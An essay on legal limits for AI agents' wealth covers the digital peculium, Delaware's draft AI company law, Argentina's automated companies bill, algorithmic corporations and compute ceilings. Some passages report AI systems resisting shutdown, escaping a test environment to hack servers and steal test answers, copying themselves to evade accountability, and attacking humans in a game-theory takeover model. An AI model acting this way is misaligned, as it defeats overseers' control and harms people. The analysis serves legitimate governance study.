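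If every seller did this, the agent could never have more than $100,000 in outstanding commitments. This is the closest any proposal for a digital peculium comes to a ceiling, although the owner could raise the limit at any time by adding money. Katz thought that keeping the list of possible claims up to date would be the hardest part. The parties would have to agree on a maximum exposure for every deal, and the register would remove that amount after a time limit or once both sides said they were satisfied.

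The name "digital peculium" comes from Pagallo, a law professor at Turin. His 2011 article *Killers, Fridges, and Slaves* compared robots to Roman slaves because the law classes both as things even though they act autonomously. He worried that a trading robot could ruin its owner, and a separate fund would limit the owner's loss. Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* (2018) takes up the idea as an alternative to electronic personhood, which he considers premature.

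The legal scholar Diana Mocanu proposes giving AI systems some legal capacity. Her paper *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2022) starts from partial legal capacity, a German doctrine that lets a company act for some purposes before its formation is complete. Legislators would give an AI system only the capacities its function required, and a registry could record that function. In later work, she proposes that an AI system could make binding transactions over assets assigned to it, and that those assets would be used to meet its liabilities. Like the Osage guardianships, the doctrine has a history of abuse, and Germany used a distorted version of it to take rights away from Jews.

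The European Parliament raised the possibility of "electronic persons" in 2017 but said in 2020 that there was no need for them. One objection to them, which Mocanu reports, was that liability means little unless the liable party has assets. An assigned fund meets that objection only if someone puts enough money in it.

Leibo and colleagues would require AI agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might cause. They compare this to an escrow account, where a third party holds money until it is due. They also suggest bank accounts that deactivate when empty, and making agents pay for their own computing power. Registered capital sets a minimum, as in Delaware's draft bill, and none of these measures stops a successful agent from growing.

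### When the fund runs out

A small fund can encourage reckless deals. Suppose an AI agent has a fund of $10,000, and its owner is not liable for anything more. The agent finds a deal with an even chance of making $20,000 or losing $50,000. On average the deal loses $15,000. But the owner can lose only $10,000, so the deal earns the owner $5,000 on average. If it fails, other people bear the remaining $40,000. With $50,000 in the fund, the owner would bear the whole loss and have good reason to stop the agent from taking the deal.

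An account that deactivates when it is empty would prevent a second bad deal, but it would not pay the people who lost $40,000 on the first. It might not even stop the agent, because Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials. They compare this to starting a "phoenix company" to escape an old one's debts. They propose giving each agent a lasting identity, tied to its human operator if it has one and backed by a substantial sum of money. Banks and sellers of computing power would have to refuse agents without such an identity.

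They also argue that an agent with property can be easier to deter, because it has something to lose. Roman slaves did, since many hoped to buy their freedom with the fund, and a master could beat or sell a slave who lost it. Heine and Quintavalla doubt that legal incentives would have any effect on AI systems themselves, though the incentives could influence producers and programmers. An agent built to keep paying for its own servers might protect its money, depending on its design and training.

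The main reply to empty funds is to add insurance and disclosure. Disclosure helps sellers, who can check the register and refuse to deal, but not a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot. The Romans had a separate rule for such wrongs, which required the master to pay for the harm or hand the slave over to the victim. Katz wonders whether someone harmed by a robot might likewise take ownership of it. A robot may be worth something, but a copy of a program is worth very little if its owner can still run the program.

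Insurance is better than the fund for accidents, and Heine and Quintavalla suggest combining the two. A $1 million policy would pay far more than a $10,000 fund, and the insurer could charge more for a dangerous agent or refuse to cover it. The law would have to require insurance, because the owners of the riskiest agents have the most to gain from going without it. Victims would still not be compensated for losses above the policy's limit.

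A more basic objection is that the proposals borrow the Roman rule most favorable to masters. Heine and Quintavalla point out that the action on the fund was one of six, and that three of the others made the master liable without a cap. A manufacturer that sets up an AI agent to buy timber resembles a master who appointed a slave to run a shop, and that master owed the full price. Limiting the manufacturer's liability to a fund would give it more protection than Roman law gave the shop's owner.

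Historians disagree about whether the capped or the uncapped actions came first. Heine and Quintavalla conclude that the choice of starting point depends on whose interests the lawmaker puts first. They think limited liability is a reasonable start for AI, because owners could experiment without fear of bankruptcy. This argument is fair for trades between businesses that can read a register, but much weaker when the losses fall on people who never agreed to deal with the agent.

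Any digital fund should also drop the master's right to deduct what he is owed before other creditors are paid. Otherwise an operator could lend its agent most of the agent's working money and collect the loan first. The wool merchant lost 40 coins this way.

Under the Roman rule most useful for capping AI agents, a sub-slave's fund counted as part of the fund held by the slave above him. If an agent may hold $100,000, any money it passes to its sub-agents should still count towards that limit. An operator could avoid the limit, however, by setting up ten unconnected agents, just as a Roman master could give each of ten slaves a separate fund.

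## Delaware's draft AI company law and Argentina's automated companies bill

The proposals for a digital peculium would set money aside for an AI agent. In 2026, Delaware and Argentina proposed going further by giving AI agents whole companies to run. Delaware's draft law confines each company to a stated purpose and requires a minimum amount of capital. It sets no maximum, so an AI agent that kept to the company's purpose could accumulate any amount of wealth.

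### Companies with nobody in them

Some legal scholars think software can already control a company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a method in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC) whose operating agreement, the contract that governs its internal affairs, requires it to do whatever a program decides. The founder then leaves, and the LLC has no members. It can still own property and make contracts as the program directs, even though the program has no legal capacity of its own. LLC statutes often require a company to dissolve after some months without members, but Bayern argued that a founder could draft the agreement to avoid this.

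Lynn LoPucki took the argument further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), concluding that software could lawfully have sole control of most kinds of company in most countries. He expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human controller is a great advantage. He also doubted that any government could enforce a ban. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a friendlier jurisdiction, as American corporations once moved to New Jersey.

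In a more hopeful 2023 article in *Science*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argued that company laws in several states already don't clearly bar a business run by an AI agent alone, and that the law should prepare for such businesses. An article on the news site Technical.ly makes the optimistic case that an LLC run by an AI would have to obey the law like any other, and that a court could order it to pay damages or stop what it was doing. The article adds that trading partners would usually insist on liability insurance, which would give the LLC a reason to comply. But a claimant could collect damages only up to the value of the LLC's assets and insurance coverage.

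Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, was more sceptical about existing law. According to Government Technology, she told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because the state's procedures have various "human touches". This objection does not address Bayern's method, in which a human starts the LLC and then leaves.

AI agents already manage small businesses as experiments. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Luna, an AI agent that chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff at a shop in San Francisco.

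### One member and an AI manager

Delaware's project began with a joint resolution in July 2025 to create a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which businesses test something new under official supervision and with some rules waived. The Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) noted that the sandbox would still need legislation. The following June, a committee published a draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which would create both the sandbox and a new kind of company to use in it, the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

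An AIC has exactly one member, who owns it. The member can be an individual or a Delaware company, partnership or trust. Only entities can apply to the sandbox, however, so an individual would have to form a company first. The manager must be an AI agent. If the AIC loses its manager, the member has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime.

The draft makes the manager a legal agent of the AIC, which the Restatement says a computer program cannot be. It also presumes that the AI agent knows any fact it holds or could work out and intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, so a claimant would not have to prove what was going on inside the software.

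The AI agent's powers are narrower than the draft's supporters have suggested. Under section 81-702, only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights, although John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits.

The draft also prevents AICs from using Bayern's method. An AIC without a member must dissolve, and one AIC cannot be the member of another. But the member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and if Bayern is right, that LLC could have nobody in it. The AIC would still have to tell its registered agent (the firm that receives its legal papers) the name of an individual who acts for the member. The draft does not make that individual responsible for the AIC's debts.

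### A purpose the member can rewrite

The certificate that creates an AIC must contain a statement of purpose, which the draft defines as a "reasonably detailed description" of the nature, purpose and scope of the business. The purpose can be anything lawful except banking. Under section 81-204, the AIC can do whatever is "necessary or convenient" for activities within the statement.

Suppose the furniture manufacturer forms an AIC to buy timber. The AIC can sign the $144,000 contract with the sawmill, or one for $14 million. It can rent a warehouse for the timber, but it cannot trade cryptocurrency with its spare cash.

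The requirement for detail should stop the member from writing "any lawful business", as most Delaware corporations do. But section 81-202 lets the member amend the statement at any time by filing a certificate. A manufacturer that wanted its AIC to trade cryptocurrency could add that to the statement, and the AIC could start trading once the certificate took effect. In 1875, by contrast, English companies could not change their objects at all.

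The sandbox adds a more useful restriction, since officials can suspend a participant for activity outside its approved application, even if its statement of purpose now allows it. That protection might not last, because Patibanda-Sanchez hopes, according to Spotlight Delaware, to move the rules for AICs into the state's permanent law if the test goes well.

### A contract outside the purpose

Suppose the timber AIC buys $40,000 of cryptocurrency on credit without amending its statement, the price collapses, and the seller demands payment. The draft has no rule on whether the contract is valid. Section 81-105 leaves such gaps to general principles of law and equity.

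The seller might be unable to enforce the contract. Section 81-204 limits the AIC's powers to its purpose, and section 81-103 treats outsiders as knowing everything in its public filings, which revives the constructive notice rule that defeated the coke supplier in *Re Jon Beauforte*. The draft expressly protects an AIC's contracts if the company fails to pay its annual tax, but not if they fall outside its purpose. It also has no equivalent of section 124, which protects Delaware corporations' contracts in this situation. A court could infer that the contract is void. If the court instead asked whether the AI agent had authority to make the contract, the seller would still struggle to show a reasonable belief that it did, because the law would treat the seller as knowing the AIC's purpose.

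The seller's best reply is that the draft provides other penalties. A court can dissolve an AIC for acting outside its purpose or order a different remedy, and the member can become personally liable. If the drafters had thought these contracts void, they would have had less need to make the member liable for them. Delaware has also largely abandoned ultra vires for corporations, so its judges would probably be reluctant to revive it for a new kind of company, but a seller should not have to risk $40,000 on that prediction.

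The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, likewise points out that a court could not determine from the draft's duties on capital, record-keeping and disclosure whether a particular contract binds the AIC. The newsletter also reports that a contract would bind only if the AI agent's compliance system could prove the agent's authority, but the June draft contains no such rule.

An AIC that tried to escape a bad bargain by pleading its own lack of power would be admitting to something for which a court can dissolve it. A customer that made the same plea to avoid paying the AIC would not face that risk. City Wall used the English rule this way against Bell Houses, and one sentence modelled on section 124 would prevent it here.

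### The minimum capital

The draft requires the AIC to be "adequately capitalized", which it defines with five tests. The company must be able to continue as a going concern, have enough capital for its business and pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum capital amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or safe, liquid securities. The Secretary of State sets the amount, but the draft gives no figure or criteria for choosing one.

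Suppose the amount is $25,000. The timber AIC has $30,000 in the bank and $70,000 of timber, and it owes $60,000. It passes the last two tests, because its $100,000 in assets exceeds the required $85,000 and it has enough cash. If it spends $10,000 of the cash on more timber, its total assets stay the same, but it fails the cash test.

An AIC cannot pay money out to its member if the payment would leave it short of capital. But it never has to pay anything out, so it can keep and reinvest all its profits, like the trustees of Thellusson's will.

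If the AIC falls below the minimum, section 81-402 requires the member to put in more money, and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the timber AIC's mistake halts another firm's production line and the AIC owes that firm $250,000. Its liabilities are now $310,000, so it needs more than $335,000 of assets and has only $100,000. Read literally, the section seems to make the member owe the AIC over $235,000, which together with its existing assets would be enough to pay all its creditors.

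But section 81-303 protects the member from the AIC's debts, even "indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", if membership is the only ground for liability. A court would have to decide which section prevails. If it followed section 81-402, an AIC would offer its owner much less protection than an ordinary LLC. If it followed section 81-303, the firm with the broken production line might recover only part of its loss.

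Experts disagree about whether the draft gives owners too much protection or too little. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would shield its owner. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed excessively generous and that nobody had properly justified it. Zeberkiewicz describes the shield as the reason a business would join the sandbox.

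### When the member has to pay

If the AIC was short of capital when it caused the harm, the claimant can try to get past the member's liability shield by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent. The shortage of capital does not by itself make the member liable.

Two kinds of misconduct remove the shield even if the AIC has plenty of capital. The first is using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft counts a violation as wilful even if the person did not know, but should have known, that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The second is causing or allowing the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its purpose.

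The words "should have known" are important because the member will not see most of what the AI agent does. If only actual knowledge counted, a member could protect itself by never looking. The draft requires the AI agent to keep a signed record of every action and lets the member read it, so a court could reasonably expect the member to check, though it is less clear how often. A manufacturer could probably not excuse six months of cryptocurrency trading by saying that it never opened the records, but it might be excused for missing a single trade among 10,000 timber orders.

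This is the draft's nearest equivalent to the English rule that makes directors liable for exceeding a company's objects. It puts the risk on someone who can control the AI agent and may have money to lose. However, the member may itself be an LLC with few assets, and the draft does not require the member's owners to pay if the member cannot. Applicants to the sandbox must prove that they are adequately capitalised, but only the AIC's member has a duty to add capital later, however little it has by then.

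### Supervision and disclosure

A committee of ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware, would decide who could join the sandbox. Each participant would have 24 months to finish its test. The sandbox would close 30 months after it started, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary appoints, would run the sandbox day to day. This administrator could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the AIC was acting, or was about to act, outside its purpose. The participant could appeal to the committee but could not appeal the committee's decision to a court. Creditors, the Secretary of State and the Attorney General could also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve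 an AIC. Applicants would have to swear that they have the technical ability to shut their AI agent down, without which an order to dissolve the company might not stop the software.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose who is behind it, its registration number, the protection from liability and the date the test ends. It must also explain how to complain and state that Delaware does not endorse it. The draft lets AICs test their services only on a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity and not an individual. Under a literal reading, an AIC could sell tables to a hotel company but not to a family. It could still affect individuals who never chose to deal with it, such as a pedestrian hit by its delivery robot.

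The AIC does not have to disclose how much money it has or what else it has promised to buy. Quinn points out that many records submitted to the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. So the sawmill would have to act as if it had read the AIC's statement of purpose, but the draft gives the sawmill no right to find out whether the AIC could pay for the timber. The register that Andrew Katz proposed would have given the sawmill more useful information.

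### Fifty companies

The draft sets no maximum on an AIC's assets, spending or contracts. The committee could impose one, because it may attach "conditions or limitations" to its approval. A member could also set one voluntarily in the statement of purpose, which has to describe the scope of the business. The manufacturer could limit its AIC to timber contracts of up to $100,000 each. The sawmill would count as knowing about this limit, but the manufacturer could remove it at any time.

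If Delaware went further and capped every AIC's assets at $100,000, an operator with $5 million could try to avoid the cap by dividing the money among 50 AICs. These figures are only an illustration, since Delaware has proposed no such cap and has not chosen the minimum capital amount.

Each AIC pays an annual tax of $1,000, so 50 would pay $50,000 a year, or 1% of the $5 million. An AIC still owns its minimum capital but has to keep it in cash or safe short-term securities. Suppose these earn four percentage points less each year than the operator's business does.

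| Minimum capital for each AIC | Cash held by all 50 | Earnings lost each year | Annual tax | Total yearly cost | Share of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | 1.4% |
| $25,000 | $1.25 million | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | 2% |
| $50,000 | $2.5 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | 3% |

The table overstates the cost for a business that would keep some cash anyway, but it leaves out the registered agents' charges and the application and filing fees, which the draft does not fix. Even so, an operator earning 10% a year on its money could afford any of these totals. A higher minimum would make splitting more expensive, but it could not reach $100,000, because an AIC's assets have to exceed its liabilities by more than the minimum, and an AIC that met a $100,000 minimum would exceed the ceiling.

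Splitting also makes large purchases harder, since none of the 50 AICs could buy a $500,000 sawmill by itself. This would matter less for a business that bought shares or rented computing power, because it could do either in small amounts.

The sandbox's admission rules would hinder the operator more than the money would. An applicant must apply separately for each innovation, and each approval lets it form one AIC. An innovation has to use an AI agent to do business "in a novel manner", and 50 copies of one timber buyer would not be 50 novel businesses. The operator could set up 50 LLCs and have each apply once. The draft does not require the application form to cover who owns the applicant, but the committee can request more information and would probably become suspicious well before the fiftieth application.

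The initial capital would be a smaller obstacle. The member has to contribute it as cash or safe securities, so the operator could not start 50 AICs with promises or equipment it already owned. Because one AIC cannot be the member of another, an AIC could not directly create a chain of subsidiaries, but it might be able to own an ordinary LLC that was the member of a second AIC.

The draft does not limit how many AICs one member can have, and it has no aggregation rule. If Delaware later let anyone form an AIC by filing a certificate, the committee's scrutiny would disappear and the operator's main remaining obstacle would be the costs in the table. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could avoid accountability by cloning themselves.

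Delaware would also have a financial reason to tolerate splitting, because it would collect $50,000 a year from the operator instead of $1,000. According to Spotlight Delaware, taxes and fees on companies already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit" to those revenues. States that competed for corporate charters in the 1890s had the same incentive and were not keen to enforce limits on size.

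### Norm Ai and the congressional inquiry

The draft's best-known advocate, Nay, has a commercial interest in it. He co-wrote the *Science* paper and is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI software for legal compliance. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for businesses to use AICs. The Innovation Attorney put the company's value at $1.2 billion in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm building it wrote the article together. The article discloses both roles, but a company that supplies compliance systems for AICs would gain if every AIC needed one.

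Their main argument is that a ban would fail. They write that AI agents will do business anyway, and that if America offers no "careful, accountable" legal form, the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. LoPucki also doubted that bans would work, but he thought that giving software a company would make it more dangerous, because it could then trade without revealing that it was software.

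The sandbox addresses LoPucki's worry about concealment, since every AIC must identify itself. It does less to bring in the businesses that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez fear will go offshore. An operator that wants to stay anonymous will not apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The sandbox is more likely to attract respectable firms that want protection from liability and would otherwise usually form an ordinary LLC with a human in charge.

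James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation in October 2026. The headline of his news release, which Targeted News Service carried, mentioned the "potential for harm" and a "lack of transparency". In a letter to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October, Comer asked for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot reports that he warned the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office replied that it was reviewing the letter.

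An operator could not escape a federal law by incorporating in another state, which is an advantage over state limits. However, Comer's inquiry is about safety, transparency and who pays for harm. It could lead to a ban on AICs or a narrower liability shield without anyone considering how much an AIC should be allowed to own.

On 19 November Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in Delaware's General Assembly. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee, had said earlier that legislators would not consider it until 2027. The proposal would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

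### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's bill, dated 29 May 2026, is simpler. A company run by AI would carry the label "Automatizada" (Spanish for "automated"), and its creditors could claim only against the company's own assets.

A supplier would learn from the label that software runs the company, which is part of what Delaware's draft law requires an AIC to disclose, but not how much the company owns or owes. The supplier could then ask for payment in advance, but the label would not help a stranger whom the company injured.

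Limited liability caps what the owners can lose but does not cap what the company can own. In Delaware, the victims of an AIC that ran out of money could at least try to make the member add the missing capital.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the scholars who proposed the algorithmic corporation objected to the bill. In *Nexus* (2024), Harari had already asked what would stop AI systems from incorporating and then using lobbying and political donations to expand their rights. A ceiling on a company's assets or political spending would address this problem more directly than a label or a minimum amount of capital. Those two measures would not prevent it, because a company can be honest about what it is, able to pay its debts and still rich enough to influence an election.

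In August the Argentine government moved to require a responsible human for these companies. The effect would depend on what that person is responsible for. Someone who had to pay the company's unpaid debts would have a strong reason to limit what the AI agent could spend. Someone who only had to receive official letters would not, and could do the job for hundreds of companies at once, as the independent manager in the Chicago bankruptcy did.

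## The algorithmic corporation and limits on compute

Argentina's bill would make an automated company pay for harm that its AI agents cause, but a victim would first have to find out which company's agents were involved. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, treat this as the main obstacle to governing AI agents by law. Their solution is the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), a company that people own and AI agents run. It would show who owns an agent's money and computing power (compute) and let a court seize both, but it would not limit how much of either an agent could have. A ceiling on compute would need further rules, which companies that rent out compute would have to apply.

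### Which agent did it?

Arbel and colleagues begin with an invented case set in 2030, in which a homeowner lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheaper models to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home connection has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheaper models no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent named in the logs.

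A human burglar has one body from the crime to the trial, but an AI agent may run on chips in several countries during a single conversation. It can copy itself, work with models from other companies and disappear when the task ends. Its operator can replace its model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original is left. Nobody can reliably read an AI system's goals from its code, so outsiders have to guess from behaviour which copies are working together.

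The article distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI agent's action to a person whom the victim can sue. "Thick" identity groups AI systems by the goals they share, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision. Suppose Anna always takes the blame for her twin, Betty, who doesn't care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are instead happy as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both.

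AI systems may differ in how much they care about their copies. In experiments from July 2025, which Arbel and colleagues cite, Palisade Research told models that shutting down a computer would destroy their only copy. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more often. Some models may therefore treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, though they may only have been responding to the wording of their instructions.

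Thin identity is enough for the timber contract, because the sawmill only needs to know that it can sue the manufacturer. Arbel and colleagues want thick identity for harm that no owner could reasonably have prevented. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, the law can punish the assistant as well as the shop, because the assistant could most easily have prevented it. They want the law to be able to penalise an AI agent in the same way.

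### A company with a key

An A-corp would have its own legal capacity. A public register would name its human owners, who would normally have limited liability. Instead of a director's signature, the A-corp would use a private key, a secret code that produces digital signatures nobody else can forge. An AI system that holds the key could commit the A-corp to anything the law allows. It could also give other AI systems narrower permissions, which may expire or cover only certain transactions.

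Suppose the furniture manufacturer's timber buyer is an A-corp. Its AI manager lets one copy of itself sign contracts of up to $10,000 and another compare prices but sign nothing. If the register publishes these limits, the sawmill's software can check a $144,000 contract in a fraction of a second and reject a signature from either copy. A published limit is easier to use than a purpose clause because the sawmill gets a yes or no and does not have to interpret a document.

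But the copy could split a large order into several small ones, and the manager could raise the limit or sign the large contract itself. Once a contract has a valid signature, the A-corp cannot escape it by arguing that a sub-agent acted ultra vires, the doctrine that let Jon Beauforte's liquidator refuse to pay the coke bill.

Like Katz's register, the key is less useful for accidents, and an agent that breaks into a network has no reason to sign its actions. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would miss such cases. They would eventually require AI agents that take significant actions to act through A-corps, and they suggest that businesses should share liability if they fail to check an agent's credentials. Investigators would still have to connect an unsigned act to an A-corp. A number on a delivery robot, like a car's number plate, would help with accidents but not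 with network break-ins.

In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same three scholars approve of how Argentina's bill makes a company's assets answer for the harm its agents cause. But they call the word "Automatizada" in the company's name "a label, not a leash", because the bill does not provide for digital keys, a register of them or disclosure of the real owners. These omissions matter to the victim of a break-in, who may know only that some AI agent was responsible. They matter less to a supplier, who already knows which company ordered the goods. The responsible human that Argentina's government proposed in August would give a victim someone to pursue, but only after the victim had identified the company.

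### Would an agent protect its money?

Pearson reports in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that Harari also objected to the bill by asking how anyone could punish an AI agent that has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, replied that an agent might fear bankruptcy or the confiscation of its assets.

Arbel and colleagues make a similar argument, which they call the "resource constraint thesis". An agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, whether stocking a warehouse or discovering a drug. Compute is the most important resource, because an agent cannot run without it and can use more of it to run extra copies or reason for longer. If the agent's resources belong to an A-corp, a court can take them. An agent that understands this should avoid acts that would lead to damages, even if it feels no fear and has no respect for the law.

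The claim about compute is convincing, but the threat of losing resources may not change what an agent does. A penalty deters only if the agent will still need the money when the court collects. Pearson describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. If those agents wanted only a perfect score, a fine several months later would not have deterred them.

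The penalty also has to reach resources the agent cares about. Pearson calls the gap between whatever makes a decision and whatever bears the consequences "the incidence problem". An agent might spread its business across several A-corps, share its key so that a signature no longer identifies one user, or do its riskiest work unregistered. It might hold cryptocurrency that a court cannot find, though Pearson points out that it must eventually buy compute, hardware or energy from people who want ordinary money. It might also rewrite its instructions so that fines no longer influence it, though it could then run short of money for its goals.

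The owner's rights weaken the threat too. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay its agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's money on their own goals. Without that arrangement, a fine would mostly take money that the owner could have taken anyway.

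### Which A-corps would survive?

Arbel and colleagues expect well-organised A-corps to emerge without much supervision. Suppose the agent that holds the key has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, and a second agent is trying to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second compare taxi fares but would not let it spend the ticket money. Some key-holders will trust the wrong agents anyway, and their A-corps will run out of money and close. The A-corps that remain should be those whose agents pursue consistent goals.

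This process might well produce consistent companies, but not necessarily careful ones. Suppose 100 A-corps each have $10,000, and each can prevent a certain kind of accident by spending $2,000 a year. An A-corp that skips the precaution has a one in ten chance each year of causing $100,000 of damage, which would bankrupt it.

The precaution is worth paying for because it prevents an average of $10,000 of damage a year. But an A-corp with $10,000 cannot lose more than that, so skipping the precaution costs it only $1,000 on average and saves it $2,000. If all 100 skip it, about 73 will still be in business after three years, each $6,000 richer than a careful competitor. Requiring each A-corp to hold at least $100,000 in capital, or to buy insurance priced to reflect its risk, would remove this advantage.

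Pearson also worries that the agents that care most about money may end up with the most of it, and that their success could push more law-abiding agents to copy them.

### Something to lose

The A-corp has no maximum size. In response to the fear that A-corps would control much of the economy, Arbel and colleagues point out that the profits from automation will go to somebody, perhaps a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also adopt a licensing system that ties an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness.

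That licensing system would be a ceiling, though the article mentions it only briefly. It would give little protection against an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave, a danger the article discusses separately. Owners could also divide their business among many A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage this, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with customers. But AT&T has no ceiling to avoid, and General Growth had hundreds of subsidiaries even without a ceiling. The public record of owners would at least provide the facts needed to apply an aggregation rule.

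Two of the same scholars have made an argument that counts against strict ceilings. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future AI systems that have goals of their own and are strong enough to threaten people but not certain to win a conflict. Under present law such a system would be somebody's property, and its owner would want to shut it down or change its goals. They represent the choices with invented payoffs:

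| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in either case, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had held back. The threat of legal punishment changes little, because the AI already expects its owner to shut it down.

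Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for civil wrongs. Humans and AI systems could then trade, and each would lose future gains by attacking. In a simplified version of their model, the two sides can trade for three rounds, and each round is worth 4 to each side. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 10 to the attacker, so three rounds of trade, worth 12, are better. With only two rounds, worth 8, attacking would be better. Even with three rounds, a side that expects an attack should attack, so peace depends on each side's confidence that the other won't.

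A ceiling could make attacking the better choice for the AI. If it reduced the AI's gain from each round of trade to 3, three rounds would be worth 9, less than the 10 from an attack. A supporter of ceilings can reply that a poorer AI would also be worse at fighting. If the same ceiling cut the value of an attack to 6, trade would still be the better choice. The effect depends on whether the ceiling reduces the value of trade more than the value of an attack.

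The model also leaves out much of the danger from accumulated wealth, because an attacker gets 10 in total, no matter how much it has already earned. If an AI could attack in the third round and keep the 8 it had earned in the first two, it would have 18, and peaceful trade would no longer be its best choice. Salib and Goldstein could answer that real trade has no known last round, so an attacker always gives up future gains. The model further simplifies by treating humanity and AI as one player each.

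They take seriously the danger that an AI system might use its wealth to become so powerful that it could attack with little loss to itself and would no longer gain from trade. They reply that conflict is almost certain in their model without rights, so rights would at worst delay it. They admit that humans might win an earlier conflict but would have no hope of winning a later one. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. They would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves, and penalise offences according to how much they helped the system gain power.

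Salib and Goldstein therefore accept limits on what an AI system may buy, but they propose no maximum on how much it may own. The two kinds of limit are hard to separate for compute, because the same chips can search for a new drug or train a more powerful AI system. A regulator may find it easier to measure how much compute an agent uses than to find out what for.

### What to count

A compute ceiling needs a unit, and each of the obvious ones gets looser as technology improves.

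| Unit | What someone has to measure | Why the limit loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Chips in use, multiplied by hours | Newer chips do more in an hour |
| Operations | Arithmetic steps the chips perform | Better software needs fewer steps |
| Spending | The bill for compute | Prices fall |

Some laws already set thresholds based on the number of computing operations. California's 2025 law on advanced AI covers models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 for some of its duties. Developers may exceed these thresholds if they accept extra obligations, so neither is a ceiling. Both also apply to training, which is usually a large planned project, whereas an agent's work may consist of thousands of small jobs.

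A spending limit is the easiest to check, but a fixed budget can soon buy much more. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index tracked the price of using models that matched GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on a test of general knowledge. The price fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. A budget of $10,000 would have bought 500 million tokens at the first price and about 143 billion at the second. An agent could not necessarily do 286 times as much useful work, because harder tasks need better models and often many more tokens.

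Epoch AI's November 2026 report *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* estimates how much the total capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew in the year to mid-2026. Prices may have fallen by much less than this growth suggests, or not at all, if demand for agents grew just as fast.

Even a slower fall in prices would undermine a fixed budget as a limit on compute. Suppose an agent may spend $10,000 a month on compute and each job costs $10 at first. It can run 1,000 jobs a month, and if the price halves every year, that number doubles every year.

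| Years later | Jobs that $10,000 buys | Budget for the original 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | $2,500 |
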